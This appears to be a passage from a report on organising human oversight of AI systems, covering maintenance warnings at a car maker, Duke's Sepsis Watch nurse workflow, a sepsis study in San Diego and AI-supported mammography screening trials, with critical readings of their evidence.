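The team may also settle on an explanation that is plausible but wrong. An inspection can confirm some explanations, and the team can check whether a new rule detects malfunctions in old data. Herrmann does not report how many rules the team added or how well they predicted later faults.

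The explanation can also help the customer if somebody puts it in terms the customer can understand and act on. Herrmann (2024) argues that transparency has to come from the people in a system as well as from its technical features. Management has to set aside time for this during normal working hours. The explanation a pump customer gets is also less certain than a Danish caseworker's explanation that a signature is missing, because it is only the specialists' best reconstruction of what the AI detected.

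Analysts and technicians learned a lot about each other's work in the process. There was also talk of passing their findings on to the departments that design and build the pumps, to eliminate recurring faults from later models. That would be closer to joint optimisation than to a compensating practice. But the existing way to reach those departments was a formal reporting system, which Herrmann considers too rigid for this.

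### Who may change the warnings

People at the car maker disagreed about who should control the warnings and what happens after them. Nobody had tried most of the options they discussed, and Herrmann acknowledges that the organisational patterns in his chapter lack empirical support. The arguments are worth considering, but there are no error rates for comparing the options.

Some interviewees expected nearly every warning to be real, though the early tests gave little reason to think so. If they were right, the software could propose a repair, find a time slot, assign staff and order spare parts, with a supervisor approving each step. This would save a lot of coordination. But the supervisor would be responsible for a whole series of robot stations, and the plant operators thought this person would lack the experience of daily maintenance. The work would also be monotonous, so the supervisor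 would be likely to approve steps without questioning them.

Middle managers expected many warnings to be wrong or not worth the expense. They considered allowing only a few authorised employees, called key users, to adjust the system and assign the resulting work. They feared that operators might otherwise manipulate the thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work. Central control would also let management track who had changed what. Interviewees objected that key users could be overburdened, would not know the equipment in detail and might base decisions on mistrust rather than expertise.

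The alternative was to leave adjustments to the operators and their teams. An operator could try out a change immediately. Experienced operators, foremen and specialist workshops would then review past cases or run a trial, and decide together whether to keep it. This would make the most of what operators know about each machine, but decisions could become so informal that nobody could reconstruct them, and management could lose control.

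The people who can best tell whether a warning is false also have to do the work if it is true. One way to manage this conflict of interest is to separate trying a change from adopting it. Herrmann and Nierhoff describe interventions that are limited in duration and scope and that people can end at any time. For example, an operator could raise the warning threshold on one robot for two weeks. The software would record the change, and someone who does not maintain that robot would have a say in whether it becomes permanent.

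The best arrangement also depends on how long the company has to keep adjusting the system. Herrmann and Nierhoff outline two possibilities. In one, a few experts make a limited number of changes while the company introduces the system, and machine learning may even be able to make these changes. In the other, new sensors and other technical changes mean the adjustments never end and require many experienced people. Key users could probably handle the first case, but they would become a bottleneck in the second.

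### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person can intervene in what an AI system does. Herrmann and the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer argue that this will not work unless the organisation enables and encourages people to intervene. They call this "keeping the organisation in the loop". *Keeping the organization in the loop* (Herrmann, 2025) applies the idea to human oversight in general. In practice, the idea amounts to a handful of duties.

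- Managers decide who may reject an output or change a setting, and under what conditions.
- They give staff enough time to inspect, ask for explanations and think about them.
- They train staff to question the system, and support those who do.
- Anyone who overrides an alarm makes sure that the others it affects can understand why. A service team, for instance, needs to know that an operator has dismissed a warning about the machine it is about to repair.
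- Someone reviews the overrides. If staff keep making the same correction, the company should change the system.
- Someone watches for new technology, contracts or laws that make the current arrangements out of date.

Reviewing overrides is probably the most valuable of these duties, because it can spare staff from correcting the same error for years. All of these duties take working time. Herrmann warns that organisations cannot assume people will be willing to oversee the AI, and that in some tasks human involvement produces worse results than letting the AI lead.

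Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, extended the idea to medical imaging. They found in the literature that similar management activities matter there, which suggests that the list applies outside factories. This does not show whether hospitals that follow the list make fewer mistakes. *Generative mechanisms of AI implementation*, a separate study of several organisations, also identifies "knowledge building and integration" as one of five mechanisms that shape how companies introduce predictive maintenance.

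### Gaps between the model, the experts and reality

Three projects outside maintenance show in more detail how specialists and data scientists learn from each other. For *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025) held 15 interviews with 11 people about AI systems for tax debt, sepsis and contractor safety. They compare what data scientists believe, what specialists believe, what the model computes and how things really are. Any two of these can differ, so there are six possible gaps.

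The contractor system belongs to a US conglomerate that has to vet the safety documents of about 80,000 new contractors a year. The software marks each safety criterion as met or not met and highlights the passages behind the result. An expert then accepts or overrides the result. In a blind test of an early prototype, a member of the safety team who had developed the criteria found that some of the disagreements with the software were their own mistakes. Data scientists now use the reviewers' comments and overrides to retrain the model.

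An Australian state revenue agency used AI to predict who would fall behind on land tax. The explanations for these predictions led staff to realise that many people who had been on payment plans in earlier years believed they still were. Some taxpayers under 35 had apparently not updated their postal addresses. The agency started emailing this age group instead of sending letters, and more of them paid on time, although Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no figures. The explanations mattered more than the predictions in this case because they showed the agency something it could fix.

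The tax model combines a neural network with a random forest, and the data scientists use the forest to show which factors matter. These factors explain only part of the combined score. If the neural network raises a taxpayer's score for some other reason, the tax officer will see the forest's factors and may take them for the whole explanation.

In the sepsis project, which had completed pilot testing, a hospital wanted to find emergency patients at risk of this life-threatening reaction to infection. The plan assumed that nurses regularly walked through the waiting area to check on patients. During development the team learned that the nurses were too busy, which they would not have discovered by working on the model alone.

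Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also describe how experts changed what they counted as a correct answer after learning from the AI. This is reasonable if the AI has exposed a real mistake, as in the blind test. But if the experts then use the revised answers to score the model, its measured accuracy will rise even where they have merely adopted its errors. The tax agency can test its model independently by checking whether people paid on time. The conglomerate would have to follow up on contractors' accidents to do the same.

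All three organisations had a say in how their systems were developed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that many organisations now buy finished products, such as chatbots, and have little influence over how well these can be explained. Such a buyer may still be able to write readable rules to run alongside the AI, as the pump team did, but only if it employs people who can work out what the rules should be.

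## Nurses as intermediaries for a sepsis alarm at Duke University Hospital

An emergency department rarely has time to discuss an unexplained alarm until staff agree on a likely cause, as the pump manufacturer's specialists could. When Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced an opaque AI system that warns of sepsis, it had a small group of nurses review the warnings and phone the physicians about them. Most of what is known about the arrangement comes from people who helped build the system or worked closely with its developers, though they are frank about its problems.

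### Why sepsis is hard to catch

In sepsis, the body's abnormal response to an infection makes organs malfunction. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays due to sepsis in the United States each year, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are ambiguous. Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* that fever and altered vital signs also occur in other inflammatory conditions, and that no blood marker is reliable enough to distinguish sepsis from them. The standard scores often detect sepsis only after it has significantly damaged organs.

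After recognising sepsis, staff have to complete a "bundle" of measures within fixed times. In the first three hours they draw blood for cultures, measure lactate (which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen) and give antibiotics. Further steps follow by the sixth hour. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff at Duke often completed some of these measures but missed the follow-up ones. Even a perfect prediction would not by itself ensure that staff completed the whole bundle.

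Duke had already tried a simpler warning score at two of its hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score produced 175,357 alerts, and that some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the score had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. This is an example of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so few of them matter.

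### What the model takes in and puts out

The new system, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning. For each emergency patient, it combines fixed facts, such as age and earlier illnesses, with ones that change during the visit, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Once an hour, a neural network suited to series of measurements calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from these data. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describe the score as the likelihood that the patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. The system does not explain the score. Clinical leaders accepted this in return for better predictions, because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them.

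A separate program checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the definition of sepsis. On an average day, about 14 patients did, and the model rated about 7 more as high risk. So roughly two thirds of the flags came from fixed criteria that anyone could have read. The nurses do not seem to have benefited, since one told Sandhu and colleagues that they did not know why a patient was in either group. The app could presumably have displayed the criteria for the larger group, leaving only the model's warnings unexplained.

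The model also uses data on what staff have already done, such as giving antibiotics or ordering tests. This improves the predictions, because a physician who orders blood cultures usually suspects an infection. But a warning may then only repeat the physician's suspicion. One physician complained of getting a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after ordering blood cultures "every single time". If the patient did have sepsis, that warning would count as a success in a test on old records, even though the physician learned nothing new from it.

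### Three months of silence

Before the launch on 5 November 2018, Duke ran a three-month silent trial, in which the system processed live data but the staff who treat patients did not receive its warnings. Silent trials can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as data arriving in an unexpected format, and they give a realistic estimate of how many patients the system will flag each day.

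Duke's team corrected the data feeds and chose the threshold for a high-risk alert. They judged that one nurse could handle up to four such alerts an hour. To validate the threshold, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases 72 hours later, when the course of the illness was clearer. They had instructions to contact the treating team about any patient who needed immediate action.

Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. If half of the warnings were correct, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points in either direction. The review also left out patients the model had not flagged.

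A silent trial is still valuable because nobody can repeat it once staff start acting on the warnings. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never meet the definition of sepsis, so a useful warning can look like a false alarm. Sendak and colleagues warn that anyone who retrains the model will have to allow for this. The car maker had the same difficulty with parts that it replaced before they broke.

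### From flag to treatment

Duke's rapid response nurses look after patients throughout the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens. During the pilot, the nurse covering Sepsis Watch carried a tablet with the app and handed it to a colleague at the end of each 12-hour shift. The app displayed every emergency patient on a coloured card: black for those who met the definition of sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

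| Step | Weakness it offsets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends its warnings to one nurse | Alert fatigue among emergency staff | The system misses a patient, so nobody calls |
| The nurse reviews the patient's record | False alarms and opacity | The nurse cannot see the patient and may wait for more data |
| The nurse phones the emergency physician | Alert fatigue, since a caller is harder to ignore than a pop-up | The call interrupts other urgent work |
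| The physician confirms or rejects sepsis | False alarms | The physician dismisses a correct warning |
| The nurse follows the bundle to completion | None; this offsets lapses by people | The reminder does not reach the person giving the treatment |

In the original workflow, nurses phoned a physician about every patient with a black or red card, so their review prepared them for the call but did not reduce the number of calls. After Sandhu and colleagues interviewed staff, the hospital dropped the call when physicians were already treating the patient for sepsis or had clearly ruled it out. Many of those calls would have been useless even when the warning was right.

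The last step also needed adjustment. At first, the nurses phoned a charge nurse who managed intake and was supposed to pass the message on. They later phoned the bedside nurse directly, because the bedside nurse would give the antibiotics.

At Duke, no patient went on the treatment list until the attending physician had independently confirmed the diagnosis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a Nevada hospital where an alert led to an order more quickly. After the system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed her dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart caught the problem by looking at the patient, which Duke's nurses could not do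 because they worked from a tablet in another part of the hospital.

The workflow does little for patients the system misses. One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Emergency staff still have to catch these cases themselves, and automation bias may make them less watchful.

### Repair work over the phone

Sepsis Watch needed a lot of repair work, the often unrecorded effort staff make to fit a new system into existing relations and routines. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had followed the project since before its launch and wrote about it in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins later found, in a report for the research institute Data & Society, that the rapid response nurses did most of the repair work.

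Before the launch, these nurses had little contact with emergency physicians, but afterwards they were phoning senior doctors about patients the nurses had never seen. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the report, notes that this reversed the usual hierarchy and caused some tension. Some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit. They worried that if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis, the call would count against them.

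The nurses found their own ways to make the calls more welcome. They grouped patients by area of the department, so that one call could cover several patients, and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Others mentioned a detail from the patient's record to show that they had read it.

The hardest question to answer was why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," nurse Dina Sarro, who co-led the team, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. She and her colleagues therefore reviewed the patient's record before calling, to be able to defend the warning with clinical facts.

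This gave the physician something to check, but the nurse's reasons were not necessarily the basis for the model's warning. A Danish caseworker who finds no signature on a form has settled the matter, whereas a nurse who finds a cough and a raised temperature has only found grounds for concern, which may have nothing to do with the risk score. Reading a record to defend a warning also doesn't test it, because many emergency patients have something in their records that would fit an infection, and a nurse who looks for support will often find it. It would be safer to look for evidence against sepsis as well, and report both.

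Some staff came up with their own explanations of how Sepsis Watch worked because they hadn't been given one. One nurse believed that it searched records for keywords, which it does not do. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians, which encourages automation bias. The developers changed their training and documentation in response to feedback from the nurses. In all their communications, they had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called Sepsis Watch a tool. This wording may have made staff more willing to accept the system but can't have helped them understand it.

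Relying on nurses to pass on the warnings also caused delays. Nurses often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident calling about a high-risk patient. If the physician was resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait another hour or two. These delays can remove much of the advantage of a model that gives four hours' notice. If the physician was not worried, the nurses did not press the point, because they were responsible for passing on the warning but had no authority over treatment.

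### Labour that the budget leaves out

Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department. Few hospitals that buy a finished product would think to budget for this kind of work.

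The nurses' daily work can eventually take more hours than the development did. If each of the 21 or so patients flagged per day takes a nurse 20 minutes of reading, phoning and following up, that adds up to 7 hours a day, or about 2,550 hours a year. The total would pass the original 8,000 hours in a little over three years. The 20 minutes are an assumption, but a hospital that counts only the software and its introduction can underestimate the work an AI system requires.

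Elish and Watkins call part of the nurses' work emotional labour, because nurses had to manage physicians' irritation as well as convey information. They argue that organisations tend to hide and undervalue such work. Several nurses took pride in the new role, however, and one preferred it to the physical work on the ward. Four of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to design the programme, so the interviewees may view it more favourably than the staff as a whole.

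Newer evidence suggests that Duke's experience is not unusual. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which workers did extra labour to make up for AI tools, which some researchers call "patchwork". In their own analysis, they attribute 83% of workplace AI incidents to systems whose traits differed from what workers wanted, such as a basic system where the task needed a precise one. They used a language model to judge whether each incident would have happened anyway. The result may help explain why extra labour arises, but it doesn't show how much there is, because they did not measure working time.

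Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated in an interview with Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. At Mount Sinai in New York, a director says an AI agent that phones patients before heart procedures saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse there testified that nurses still have to check its work. The director's figure overstates the saving if it leaves out the time spent checking.

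This work is still necessary with newer models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals use. Across 227,091 hospital stays, the updated model still produced many alerts, and only a low share of them were correct. The researchers advise hospitals to set up workflows for managing false alerts.

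### What Duke measured before and after the launch

The most detailed figures on treatment at Duke come from before the launch of Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues report on 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018. Of these, 62% received antibiotics within three hours, 51% received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures in that time, and 8.9% died in hospital. The article contains no clinical results from after the launch. Later reviews have confused the timing. Riahi and colleagues, for example, present the 62% as an improvement due to Sepsis Watch, although the same sentence dates it to before the system's introduction.

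The evidence from after the launch is much thinner. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports in *Sepsis Watch* that three-hour bundle compliance doubled during the six-month pilot compared with the average of the previous two years, but it gives neither rate. Doubling the 51% above would exceed 100%, so the institute must have used a different measure or a lower starting point. The government was also moving towards publishing hospitals' compliance at the time, which gave Duke another reason to improve. Amusa and colleagues attribute the doubling to Sendak and colleagues, who do not report it. A promotional profile, *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, credits the system with a 31% fall in mortality, but it is not an evaluation.

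Duke planned an evaluation with bundle compliance as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the study as completed. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who tested a similar system, wrote in January 2024 that no results on patient outcomes had been published.

Compliance is in any case a poor proxy for survival, because hospitals can do more of what the government's compliance measure counts without saving more patients. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, which covered 117,510 patients at 114 US hospitals around the time the measure was introduced. Lactate testing rose at once, but the share of patients who died in hospital or went into hospice care did not change. The study does not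 show that faster antibiotics are useless, because the trend in antibiotic use did not change either.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Riahi and colleagues report that the test covered 205,005 visits to four departments and that the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that the model can rank patients outside Duke, but it doesn't show how many of a day's warnings will be false, and the test did not cover the nurses' phone calls.

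### The COMPOSER study in San Diego

The researchers in San Diego did publish results for patients, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). They studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. In earlier tests it had an AUROC of about 0.94. But at the threshold the hospitals chose, which catches 80% of cases, false alarms outnumbered real ones, as with the robots, and only about 20% of alerts were correct.

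COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score if the patient's data look too different from the examples it learned from. This is a kind of envelopment inside the software, and it cut false alarms by 75% in previous work.

San Diego's workflow is simpler than Duke's. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, an alert shows the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. San Diego also held a silent trial, in which physicians reviewed the outputs in real time and the developers adjusted the algorithm. After the launch, nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only about 6% without answering. In more than half of the answers, the nurse said they would notify a physician.

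The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, 5,065 in the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 and 1,152 in the 145 days after. Boussina and colleagues used a statistical model to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, accounting for the season, Covid-19, patients' age and how ill they were, and compared the forecast with the actual results.

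| Outcome | Before the launch | Forecast without COMPOSER (95% interval) | Actual result after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Bundle completed | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Average change in organ damage score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.6–3.8) | 3.56 |
| Transfers to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5 points, which corresponds to 22 more survivors among 1,152 patients. But it was only 0.8 points lower than before the launch, or about 9 fewer deaths. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether mortality would otherwise have risen, as forecast. A rise is plausible, because the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter.

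Bundle compliance rose at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly only at the one that mainly serves disadvantaged patients. The departments also recorded more sepsis patients after the launch, about 7.9 a day, up from 7.2. If the alerts led staff to identify milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The typical severity of illness was the same in both periods, which makes this less likely. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients who triggered an alert but turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

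### Separating the model from the nurses

San Diego introduced the model together with an alert, training for nurses, regular feedback and a new way to contact physicians. Any of these could have helped, so the comparison would have a similar weakness even if the forecast were perfect.

Let r₀ be the death rate under the old routine, r₁ the rate with the new nurse workflow and a simple rule-based alert, and r₂ the rate with the same workflow and the deep-learning model. Then

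r₀ − r₂ = (r₀ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂).

The study estimates the left-hand side, which is the total of the two brackets. The first bracket is what the workflow achieves with a simple alert, and the second is what the better model adds. The total could be the same whether the second is large, zero or negative.

Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses answered that they would notify a physician. In one example from Boussina and colleagues, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics is 7.7 hours with that answer and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspects no infection. But nurses probably chose to notify a physician when the patient looked ill, and such patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

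According to Royer, Elish and Watkins similarly wondered whether care at Duke had improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than because of the app's alerts. One emergency physician told Sandhu and colleagues about waiting for the Sepsis Watch nurses to call and imagining them upstairs, looking down on the department. Such vigilance could help patients whom the model had never flagged.

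Simpler systems can help too. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies covering a total of 19,580 patients and found lower mortality with sepsis alerts in general, including manual notifications. At WellSpan Health, remote nurses screen alerts from customised settings in the record system and then contact the clinical team (AHRQ, *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis*, 2023). This is close to the middle arrangement in the equation.

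Sendak and colleagues suggest a trial that would randomly assign whole hospitals or departments to Sepsis Watch or usual care. This would account for seasonal and other changes over time, but it would still test the nurses and the model together. To separate their effects, some departments would need the same nurses and phone calls, but with a simple alert instead of the model. If those departments did as well as the ones using Sepsis Watch, a hospital could keep the nurses, drop the opaque model and let the nurses tell physicians exactly why they were calling.

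## Who reads the mammogram, and in what order, in breast cancer screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer can check an AI system's output directly, because they look at the same X-ray image, or mammogram, that it analyses. The nurses at Duke who phoned physicians about sepsis had no such check, since they could not see the patients. But the output can also mislead radiologists, and screening programmes differ in how much of it radiologists see before forming their own opinion. The evidence is better than for sepsis alarms and includes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

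### Two radiologists and a consensus meeting

European screening programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues describe the routine at a Stockholm hospital in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists read the images without knowing each other's conclusions. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. Otherwise, two radiologists discuss the images at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The two radiologists flagged 4,104 of the 55,581 women in the study. After the consensus meetings, radiologists recalled 1,629 of these women, of whom 250 had cancer.

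Radiologists therefore spend most of their time on images of healthy women, and the second reading roughly doubles the work. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes would like AI to take over some of the reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier detection programs, from the early 2000s, produced too many false marks and did not improve accuracy in a large study of everyday practice.

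A second reader finds more cancers only by catching some that the first one misses. If one reader misses a share m₁ of cancers, the other misses a share m₂, and their misses are unrelated, the share missed by both is m₁ × m₂. If they tend to overlook the same cancers, that share is larger.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists and the AI system Transpara read every mammogram independently, and together they found 115 cancers. The average radiologist missed 27 of them and the AI missed 13. If the misses had been unrelated, the two radiologists would both have missed about 6 cancers, and a radiologist and the AI would both have missed about 3. The actual numbers were 10 and 4. The AI was the better partner mainly because it missed fewer cancers than the average radiologist, but its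 misses also seem to have overlapped less with a radiologist's. These counts are minimums, because they leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss different kinds of cancer. Of 14 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, the AI found 13 and the average radiologist 7. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the AI found 8 and the average radiologist 10. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep a human reader even if the AI finds more cancers overall.

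Using the AI as a third reader found 10 more cancers but took a lot of extra work. Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. Nine of the 10 cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type with a comparatively good prognosis. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (2023) evaluated a similar arrangement in which a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged; this review takes less time than a meeting.

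### Three ways to add the AI

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI for triage. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores below 10, and two read the rest, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images, but the radiologists were told to switch these marks on only at the end of their reading.

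In ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues used a different AI system as an independent reader alongside two radiologists. All three read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see everything. The researchers then worked out from the records what one radiologist and the AI, or the AI alone, would have found. They excluded women with breast implants, a simple form of envelopment, because nobody had validated the software for them.

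*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, an observational study of the German programme in which two radiologists still read every image. The software puts a "normal" tag, visible in the radiologists' worklist, on images it rates as clearly unsuspicious. For images it rates as highly suspicious, it displays nothing at first. If the radiologist then judges such an image to be normal, an alert called the safety net points to the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

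| Arrangement | What the radiologist knows at first | If the AI misses a cancer | If the AI raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The risk score, but not the marked spots | One radiologist reads the image, knowing that its score is below 10 | Two radiologists read the image and can dismiss the alarm |
| ScreenTrustCAD, with one radiologist and the AI | Nothing from the AI | One radiologist reads the image, uninfluenced by the AI | A consensus meeting discusses the case |
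| PRAIM | Whether the image has a "normal" tag | Two radiologists read the image, but a "normal" tag may make them less careful | An alert interrupts a radiologist who has judged the image normal |

### What the MASAI trial found

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists covered both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

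| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. This is the strongest result for any arrangement described so far. Their hours of work may have fallen by less than 44%, because the remaining readings may take longer if they include more difficult images.

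The radiologists clearly did not just follow the AI. It gave 3,800 women the top score, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. The radiologists were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled everyone with the top score, the false alarms would have outweighed the gains.

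The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The medical news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which the trial did not establish.

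Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). The other 65 or so may be cancers that will surface later in the group screened without AI. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. Chance may also account for part of the difference.

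Some signs suggest that the additional cancers matter. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although the researchers present that comparison as descriptive only. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

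### What PRAIM adds

PRAIM covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, so it gives a better idea of everyday use. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and the AI group ended up with more images that the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues therefore adjusted for the software's rating and for which radiologists had read the images. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. So more than half of the estimated gain in detection depends on the statistical model being right. A placebo analysis, which should find no effect, found almost none,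 but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way.

In PRAIM, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. This makes overdiagnosis a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 ended in a cancer diagnosis, a high yield compared with the sepsis alarms, given how rare breast cancer is among screened women. These 204 cases made up 12% of the cancers in the AI group, though the other radiologist would probably have caught some of them without the alert.

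Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading images tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds for images with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read the tagged images, detection would still be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists would have skipped more than half of the examinations in the AI group and missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers.

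### How a wrong suggestion affects radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

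Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Part of the gap in each group probably comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy, rather than wrong ones lowering it. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that nothing was at stake for any patient.

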